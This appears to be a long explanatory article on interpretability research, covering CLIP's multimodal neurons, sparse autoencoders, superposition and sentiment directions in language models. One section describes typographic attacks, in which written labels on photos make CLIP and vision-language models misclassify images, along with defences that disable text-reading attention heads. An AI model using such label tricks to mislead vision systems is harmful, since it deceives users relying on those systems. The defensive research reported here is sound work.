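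The team was inspecting CLIP on purpose, with methods its members had used on other image networks for years. But as far as the record shows, they weren't looking for a unit that responded to the same concept in both pictures and writing. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the team was surprised at how many of the categories seemed to mirror neurons recorded in the human brain.

The brain comparison seems to have come after the discovery. The statement credits Nick Cammarata with drawing the connection, "which became the overall framing of the article". Nothing in the statement suggests that OpenAI went looking for a Halle Berry neuron, though a headline such as The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* could give that impression. In hindsight the team thought the units were natural, because if the text network represents topics, either the image network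 has to develop visual counterparts or the text network has to stop representing them.

### When a written label overrides the object

Once the team realized that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford suggested trying to fool it with text, and Chelsea Voss tested the idea. These "typographic attacks" require only a pen and paper. If someone sticks a note naming one object onto a different object, CLIP may classify the second object as the one named.

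A toy calculation shows how writing on a photograph can change CLIP's classification. OpenAI described a finance unit that responds both to piggy banks and to a string of three dollar signs. Suppose the score for "piggy bank" is twice this unit's value, and the score for "dog" is twice the value of a dog unit. For a photograph of a dog, the dog unit might be at 1.5 and the finance unit at 0, so "dog" scores 3 and "piggy bank" scores 0. If someone writes dollar signs across the photograph, the finance unit might rise to 2, which gives "piggy bank" the higher score, 4 to 3, even though the dog unit hasn't changed. The classifier uses only the units' values, and the finance unit's value doesn't indicate whether it came from an object or from writing.

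To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues printed a word at the same eight places on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They counted a success when the top answer changed to the target class. These are the results for a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's internal state:

| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
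| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers picked words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. They found "shark" by trying the names of ImageNet classes, but found the other three by looking for units sensitive to particular text. Their descriptions of those units were therefore good enough to predict mistakes, but this doesn't prove that the units cause the mistakes, because writing on a photograph changes many units at once.

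The weakness is still common, but it varies widely between models. *SCAM* (2025) compared models on photographs with and without misleading handwritten labels. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99% accuracy without the labels to 40% with them. Models of the same design trained on other data scored between 58% and 75% with the labels, and some models from the related SigLIP family stayed above 84%. So training data makes a large difference, and a model can learn to match images with text without being this easy to fool.

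### Finding the parts that read

Early defences did not target the mechanism behind typographic attacks. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) trained an extra token to put in front of each class name and didn't alter CLIP. According to *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), other defences transformed CLIP's output or fine-tuned the model on synthetic attacks.

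In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the components that carry the text in CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer. The transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats each one as a token. It also adds a class token, which gathers information from the patches to represent the whole picture.

The researchers printed a wrong class name on each image and trained two probes at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually. The word probe did poorly until the second half of the network, then improved sharply and exceeded 99% accuracy by the last layer.

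To find out which attention heads were responsible, the researchers placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, what share of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the text. In the smallest model, only a few heads scored far above average. All were in the second half of the model, and the word probe began to improve only after them. The researchers then forced the class token in selected heads to put a chosen share of its attention on itself and the rest on the patches. Giving the patches less attention weakened the attacks and giving them more strengthened the attacks, which is causal evidence of a kind the 2021 attacks could not provide.

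Their defence, also called Dyslexify, checks the heads in order of score. It switches off each head whose removal improves accuracy on attacked images, and stops before accuracy on ordinary images has dropped by one percentage point. It removed at most 10.1% of a model's heads. On three sets of photographs with real misleading labels, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. On ordinary images, accuracy usually fell by less than one point, and by 1.74 at most.

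These results are consistent with the earlier account, since Goh and colleagues studied convolutional layers, which have no attention heads. But they shift the focus from the units that represent a concept to the route by which text reaches the final summary of the picture. In these transformers, blocking that route helps even if every concept unit is left unchanged.

Two papers from one group have since refined the search for the heads. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) sampled random directions in each head's output and calculated how strongly each depended on attention to text. The table shows average accuracy over five CLIP models on the three sets of labelled photographs, calculated from the paper's figures.

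| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

The group's other paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaced the random directions with a learned dictionary of features for each head. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 points on the largest model, though the abstract gives a drop of at most 1%. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced the drop to 0.4 points.

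These defences are much less effective in vision-language models, which pass an image network's output to a language model to answer questions about pictures. When Liu and colleagues switched off the text-reading heads in seven such models, accuracy on attacked questions rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated difficulty because their method protects only the class token, while many vision-language models also use the patch vectors, which still contain the text. But Liu and colleagues removed the heads' output for the patches as well, so other parts of the network probably carry text too.

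Hufe and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to get around their defence, on the grounds that no gradient is available for optimizing a written word. That reason is not very convincing, because Goh and colleagues found several of their attacks by trying one class name after another.

### Multimodal neurons in a model that had only seen text

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) bears on whether multimodal neurons come from training on pictures and captions together. It studied a system whose two main parts had been trained separately. The image network, BEIT, was trained without text, and the language model, GPT-J, was trained without images. They were connected only by a matrix, trained on captioned images, that converted BEIT's output for each of 196 image patches into a vector GPT-J could take as input. GPT-J's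 weights stayed fixed, yet the system could write captions.

The translation from patches into words had to happen inside GPT-J, because the matrix did not appear to do it. When the researchers looked up the five tokens nearest to each converted patch, these matched the picture no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors. On an automatic measure of how well text fits an image, the average scores were 19.17 for the patches and 19.22 for the random vectors.

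The researchers searched the feedforward layers, where each unit adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They ranked the units by multiplying each one's value by the effect that a small change in that value would have on the score of the caption's first noun. They then converted the fixed vectors of the 100 highest-ranked units into their most probable words. One unit in layer 14 was active on the parts of a picture that showed a horse, and its words included "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

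About half of the high-scoring units produced mostly recognizable words, and the researchers based their word comparisons on those units. The words matched the pictures almost as well as GPT-J's full captions (23.43 against 23.62), while words from units paired with the wrong pictures scored 21.74. GPT-J had presumably learned to write about horses from text alone, and the matrix let pictures activate the units GPT-J already used for that.

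These units are multimodal in a different sense from CLIP's. They respond to a picture and make the model more likely to produce a related word, whereas CLIP's Spider-Man unit responds to pictures of both a spider and the word "spider". They also act together in large numbers. When Schwettmann and colleagues removed 6,400 of the highest-scoring units, about 1.4% of the units in GPT-J's feedforward layers, the probability of the noun fell by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random units from the same layers had almost no effect.

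## Does a single neuron really hold the concept it seems to hold?

Calling a unit "the sentiment neuron" or "the Spider-Man neuron" implies four claims about it. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a unit can pass the test for one and fail the others.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The unit's value rises and falls with the concept | Better accuracy than luck or an untrained network would give |
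| Selectivity | The unit responds to nothing else | Inputs from several sources, across the unit's whole range of values |
| Necessity | The model does worse without the unit | Ablation inside the model, of the unit and of any copies |
| Recurrence | A retrained model has a unit like it | Several training runs that start from different random weights |

### How well would the luckiest unit do?

Researchers often find a unit like this by searching through thousands, and the best of them can look impressive even if none of them represents the concept. Suppose 4,096 units take values unrelated to sentiment, and you use each one to classify 100 reviews, half of them favourable. A unit gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of 4,096 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, so the best unit gets about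 50 + 3.6 × 5 = 68 right. If you reported only that unit, it would look like a weak sentiment detector.

Luck matters much less in a larger test. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.32 percentage points and the luckiest unit's expected score to about 51%. The sentiment unit scored 92.3%, so luck in the search can't explain its score.

### Interpreting networks that have learned nothing

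Coin tosses are a weak comparison, though, because even an untrained network's units depend on the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of spots tested, so it found some in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

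The 2025 paper describes a similar exercise with BERT, a Google language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from IMDB, some components of the internal state correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success. A correction for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. But the probe can succeed because a random network, though it has learned nothing about films, still turns "great" and "awful" into different vectors, and the probe can learn from the labels which vectors go with which sentiment. A fair test therefore compares a trained network with the same network before training, as the Google team did when it found its face unit.

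In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite another model's internal states as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the feature was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models.

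Features in the random copies tended to respond to one token or a handful, however deep the layer, while features in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that is active only on the word "horse" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the model has learned nothing. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that a model learned its features, though Heap and colleagues stress that their result doesn't make the features of trained models meaningless.

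Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model trained and randomized the dictionary instead. They kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

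Some researchers now run such controls on their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on examples leaves a detectable trace in its internal states. The trace was just as clear when the researchers replaced their trained dictionary with a random one. It was 16.4 standard deviations from ordinary variation between runs, compared with 15.9 for the trained dictionary. The trace therefore doesn't depend on anything the dictionary learned, although the researchers tested only one random dictionary.

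A method can also pass this kind of test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes searching for meaning in the raw coordinates of three language models and of versions with random weights. In two of the random models, none of 175 features reached the required score, and in the third only 11 did. A search without labels produced one supposed feature across all three random models, for a jumble of tokens that included "itched" and "installed". So although some scores can't tell trained networks from random ones, not everything researchers find in a trained network would also turn up in a random one.

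### One unit, three meanings

It is hard to show that a neuron responds to only one concept, because researchers can test it only on the inputs they have. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, mentions a neuron that looked like a detector for horse racing until researchers generated new contexts and found that it responded to racing in general.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a more serious version of the problem. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave a unit its highest values. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a set of novels described people taking things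 out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions might have concluded that the unit was a song-title neuron.

To see how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without telling them whether the set contained top examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
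|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random selections rarely had them. But random directions produced patterns as often as single units did, and each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection therefore tend to be neighbours, which resemble each other. Their resemblance reflects where they sit in the space, and you can learn very little from it about the direction itself. Some directions were consistent across collections, though. For 1.9% of pairings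 between a unit and a common token, the token in all four collections became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose, a much higher share than chance would produce.

The "units" in this experiment are coordinates of BERT's final residual stream, which need not be special directions, so the result may not apply to a memory cell in an LSTM or a unit in CLIP. But it does show that, in any network, the examples from a single dataset that activate a unit most strongly are poor evidence of its selectivity.

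### Taking the sentiment unit away

Radford and colleagues thought the sentiment unit held almost all the sentiment information in their network, but they hadn't checked whether the other 4,095 units could predict sentiment without it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ran that check in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They used the original network's weights and fitted a new classifier for each set of inputs, with their own training and test split.

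| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and raised it slightly on the Treebank. On all four datasets, the remaining units together did better than the sentiment unit alone.

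Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 units picked at random. Most of them beat the sentiment unit. Only about one in 41 random sets of this size includes the sentiment unit, so the other units must have carried the signal. Sentiment is therefore not stored in one place. The sentiment unit is still unusual, since it took about a hundred typical units to match it, although a few other single units came close.

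The experiment can't show whether the language model needs the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the classifier's inputs but left it in the network that read the reviews. In an LSTM, the state after one character feeds into the gates for the next, so the other units may have received some of their sentiment information from this one. A direct test would hold the unit at a neutral value while the network reads, then measure how much worse it predicts the next character. The 2017 experiment that fixed the unit's value showed that the unit can change the tone of generated text, but didn't test whether the network needs the unit to do so.

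### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did remove units inside the network, and asked whether the ones with a clear preference mattered most. They worked with image classifiers and measured each unit's preference for a class with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

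Here *μ*max is the unit's average value for the class it responds to most, and *μ*rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit active only for cats scores 1, and one with no preference scores 0.

The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted the increase, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units raised the loss no more than removing others.

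Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which generalized well depended less on individual units. Networks trained on photographs with shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general. This limit matters for the sentiment unit, because favourable and unfavourable were not classes in that network's training.

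Defenders of single units have several good replies. One is that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance for recognizing a single class, such as ski resorts. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if removing a unit lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on one class and has no effect on the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 points. Feucht and Bau report that when researchers looked at individual classes in the scene classifier with the "snow" unit, the more interpretable units were also more important for classification.

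Redundancy is a deeper problem for ablation. Suppose a network classifies a review as favourable when the sum of units A and B is more than 1, and each unit outputs 2 for favourable reviews and 0 for the rest. If you remove either unit, the total for a favourable review is still 2 and the answer doesn't change. Both units therefore look unnecessary when tested one at a time, but if you remove them together, the network can no longer recognize a favourable review.

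Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, encourages a network to copy information from one unit to others. The *Dead Salmons* paper describes a related "hydra effect", in which other pathways compensate when a researcher removes a component. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that later work confirmed the 2018 results for single units, but that removing many units cumulatively suggested selectivity is beneficial. The paper adds that ablating a trained network can show only what that network relies on, not whether it had to develop selective units to learn the task.

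Removing a unit may have little effect even if the unit has a role, because other units may carry copies of its signal. But if that is why the sentiment unit seems dispensable, then it is one member of a group, and "the sentiment neuron" is the wrong name for it.

### Which units come back after retraining?

If a unit's role comes from the data and the task, it should reappear when the network is retrained from different random weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this under favourable conditions, comparing five language models that differed only in their random starting point. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in each of the other four whose values correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens.

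In this search, the best match among tens of thousands of units will correlate to some degree by chance. To correct for that, the researchers mixed the units of each layer at random and searched again among the mixtures. They subtracted the best correlation among the mixtures from the best among the original units, and called a unit universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was more than 0.5. A unit with correlations of 0.8 for its best match and 0.2 for its best mixture would qualify, while one with 0.6 and 0.3 would not.

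In the medium-sized version of GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units qualified, a little over 1%, compared with 4.16% in the small version. Gurnee and colleagues took this as further evidence that studying single units is the wrong way to understand most of what a network does.

The few universal units were unusually easy to interpret. Most responded rarely but strongly, as you would expect of a unit with one specific function. Many detected a particular word. Others responded to the position in the text, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical writing. Of the 26 letters, 18 had a unit of their own. Many universal units had near-duplicates in the same model, and this kind of redundancy makes ablation results hard to interpret.

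The exact percentage means little because it depends on the cutoff. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on five small GPT-2 models three quarters of the way through training. They found that 5.71% of units were universal at a cutoff of 0.5, 11.33% at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one stage of training were still universal at the next.

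Nandan and colleagues also removed all the universal units at once, which partly avoids the problem of copies, and the models' predictions changed substantially. They report that removing all the other units, about 94% of a model's feedforward units, made little difference. That result is surprising enough that another group should check it before anyone relies on it.

A concept can also recur across training runs when no single unit does. If one run stores it in one unit and another spreads it over twenty, a search for matching pairs of units would miss it.

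### What survives

The sentiment unit has reappeared in retrained networks. Donnelly and Roegiest found a strongly predictive unit when they trained the network again, as NVIDIA had in its own reproduction. In both cases, high values went with unfavourable reviews, the reverse of the original. The sign is arbitrary because the network can predict characters equally well with either one.

The sentiment unit does less well on selectivity, partly because "sentiment" can mean either the tone of the words or the verdict of the review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Treebank, the accuracy of the classifier on all 4,096 units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. One extra word hardly affected the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text stayed at about 89% or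 higher in the same tests. This suggests that the network's final state follows the tone of the latest words more than the verdict of the review, though they didn't run the experiment on the sentiment unit alone.

In this kind of network, training reliably produces a unit that tracks sentiment very well. But the network also stores sentiment elsewhere, and these experiments don't establish how much it depends on that unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of newer models, a single direction, which need not match any single unit, captures most of the sentiment signal, and that changing the models' internal state along that direction affects their output.

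Goh and colleagues checked only a few of CLIP's units across their full range of values, and the evidence on selectivity is best for those. The check changed the interpretation of the "Ghana" unit, so the names of the unchecked units are less certain. Some units appeared in every CLIP model the team examined, and others in only some. Those models differed in size as well as in starting weights, which makes this a harder test of recurrence than the one for GPT-2.

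The evidence is weakest on whether CLIP needs a particular unit to recognize a concept. The team's blank-image test showed that emotion units can influence CLIP's answer, but not whether CLIP would fail to recognize Spider-Man without unit 244. The comparison with the brain is also weaker than it looked in 2021, since Feucht and Bau note that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the original Halle Berry study, now doubts that line of work. Researchers who study newer versions of CLIP often don't start from single units. *From What to How* (2025) describes individual units in transformers as often impossible to interpret, and uses sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful directions instead.

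## Why did researchers move from single neurons to directions and learned features?

The CLIP team could explain most of the units it sampled, but 18% of the sample responded to several unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and they are even more common in language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic inspected 50 random units in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in multiple unrelated contexts.

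A polysemantic unit is hard to use. If a unit has the value 0.5 both when a text is about rain and when it is about taxes, you can't tell the topic from the value. Setting the unit to zero damages the model's handling of both topics, so you learn little about either from the ablation. As with sentiment, other units may also carry part of the signal. Researchers therefore began to look for features along directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of units, and to use a second network to find those directions.

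### Storing three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is that a network has more features to represent than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small networks to show how this can work. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a network gives each feature one of these directions and tolerates some interference, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

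Here is a small example with two units and three features, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- chess = (−1, 0)
- rain = (0.5, 0.87)
- taxes = (0.5, −0.87)

The first unit has the same value for rain and for taxes, so it is polysemantic even though each feature has its own direction. The network stores a text by adding the directions of the text's active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction, then changes a negative result to zero. The last column below gives the sum of the squared differences between the final readings and the correct ones.

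| Active features | Stored vector | Totals for chess, rain, taxes | Final readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | (0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Rain and taxes | (1, 0) | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only rain is active, interference gives each of the other features a reading of −0.5, which the cutoff at zero removes. When two features are active, the interference halves both readings.

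The cutoff makes the difference between a network that uses superposition and one that doesn't. For a network without it, Elhage and colleagues give a loss of roughly

Σ*ᵢ* *Iᵢ*(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σ*ᵢ*≠*ⱼ* *Iⱼ*(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²

where *Wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and *Iᵢ* is its importance. The left-hand sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the cost of interference. If all three features have an importance of 1, giving two of them a unit each and dropping the third costs 1. The 120-degree arrangement leaves nothing out, but each of the six ordered pairs adds (−0.5)² = 0.25, for a total of 1.5. A network without the cutoff does better to drop a feature. With the cutoff, negative interference costs nothing as long as only one feature is active at a time, so the 120-degree arrangement is better.

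Superposition therefore works better than dropping a feature when features are rare. Suppose each feature is active in a fraction *p* of texts, independently of the others. The average error is *p* if the network drops one feature and 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³ if it stores all three. When *p* is 5%, the errors are 0.05 and 0.004, so storing all three is much better. When *p* is 50%, they are 0.50 and 0.56, so dropping one is slightly better.

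Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

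The team thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Polysemantic units do become more common in the later layers of Inception v1, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer, which is an encouraging sign. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, still explains polysemantic units this way, and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones.

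### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

In the example the directions are known in advance. In a real model, a researcher has only the internal states and has to work out which directions produced them. A sparse autoencoder does this in the following steps, in the version Templeton and colleagues used:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its internal state *x* at one layer, token by token.
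2. For each of a large number of candidate features, compute an activation *fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · *x* + *aᵢ*), where ReLU changes negative numbers to zero.
3. Rebuild the state as a sum of the active features' directions, *x̂* = *c* + Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢdᵢ*.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust *eᵢ*, *aᵢ*, *dᵢ* and *c* so as to lower the loss ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖.
5. Look at the texts that give each feature its highest values, and guess what it represents.

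The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the copy. The rest is an L1 penalty like the one that revealed the sentiment unit, but applied to activations instead of a classifier's weights. This penalty includes the length of *dᵢ* because the autoencoder could otherwise keep the penalty low by using tiny activations and very long directions.

The penalty makes the autoencoder favour directions like the ones in the example. The autoencoder needs activations of 0.5 and 0.87 to rebuild the state for rain, (0.5, 0.87), from the two original coordinates, for a penalty of 1.37*λ*. With a single direction for rain, it needs only one activation of 1, for a penalty of *λ*.

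The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how active a feature is. If the rain feature's true activation is 1 and the autoencoder's estimate is *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest when *f* = 1 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Researchers call this shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced it by separating deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is.

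Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's state. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

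Researchers also checked whether the autoencoder's features just duplicated single units. For 82% of the features they tested, no unit in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the feature.

### Sentiment along a direction

In transformers, researchers looked for sentiment along a direction rather than in a single unit. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023; later version titled *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*) used five methods to find this direction. The simplest subtracted the average internal state at adjectives like "horrible" from the average at adjectives like "incredible". The five resulting directions were similar, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99 (1 means identical), and none was concentrated in a few coordinates.

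The researchers then removed the direction inside the model while it processed text. They tested Pythia-2.8b, an openly available language model, on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contained a comma and that the model had already classified correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%. The middle column below shows how much the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers shrank.

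| What the researchers removed | Fall in score gap | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 82% |
| All information specific to each comma | 17% | 81% |
| Random directions, all tokens | Under 1% | Over 99% |

Removing the direction everywhere eliminated 76% of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly half of that loss came from removing it at the commas alone.

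The model appears to use commas, which have no sentiment of their own, to store summaries of the phrases before them. Tigges and colleagues tested this with short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They held the attention weights fixed and swapped in information from a story with the preferences reversed. Doing this at the words of the phrases reduced the score gap by 38%, and doing it at the commas reduced it by 37%. In another version, with 22 irrelevant tokens after each statement, the full stops mattered 15% more than the words before them. The 2017 sentiment unit also changed value at the ends of sentences, so both kinds of network may update a running estimate of sentiment there.

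The size of these effects depends on how the researchers chose the direction. They removed one found by a method that searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the model's answer. In a smaller Pythia model, swapping values along such a direction flipped 53.5% of answers on the Treebank, while directions from the other four methods flipped 12 to 17%. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that their direction could be split into more specific kinds of sentiment. Still, random directions had almost no effect, so these experiments give much better evidence that a model uses its representation of sentiment than anyone has for the original unit.

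### From bridges to emotions

The features in Claude 3 Sonnet resemble CLIP's neurons. One feature is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. This shows that the model uses the same direction for pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it, though Claude 3 Sonnet itself accepts images and so didn't learn about pictures from text alone. In one respect the result is stronger than CLIP's, because CLIP's image neurons received writing only as pixels.

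When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on coding errors in Python, C and Scheme, but not on a misspelling in an English sentence. Raising this feature made the model produce an error message for correct code. When the researchers set it far below zero, the model responded to faulty code with the output that a correct version would have produced.

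The CLIP team never found a San Francisco unit, but the smallest Sonnet dictionary has a San Francisco feature. Two more specific features replace it in the medium dictionary, and eleven replace it in the largest. This supports the idea that a model can represent a concept without a dedicated unit, but the number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, yet even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

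Researchers have since used directions to study emotions and the character that a chatbot presents. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) trained probes on a language model's internal state partway through a sentence to predict how positive, anxious or admiring the finished sentence would be. Even a common word like "but" could change the prediction greatly. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions like "How do you feel?", the features that became active included ones for ghosts and souls, for AI becoming self-aware and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. The team warned against reading much into this, because a model might use its emotion features to explain that it has no emotions.

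Later studies looked at how such representations affect behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the work suggests that such representations may develop because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. According to *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, a forum post on this research, the team changed the model's behaviour by steering it along the emotion directions. The post also describes work by Wang and colleagues that traced emotional expression to particular attention heads and units.

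Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, says the experiments suggest that a kind of "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. Steering shows that a direction influences what the model does, as fixing the sentiment unit's value did for that unit in 2017, but it can't show whether the model feels anything.

### Did the early finds cause the change?

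According to later papers, the sentiment unit and CLIP's neurons contributed less to the move from single neurons to directions and learned features than one might assume.

The idea of directions is older than the sentiment unit. Elhage and colleagues recount that Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013, four years before the sentiment unit, that arithmetic works on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty lie along directions. Elhage and colleagues list the sentiment unit among several examples of interpretable neurons, then note that such work had met with scepticism, citing the papers by Morcos and by Donnelly and Roegiest.

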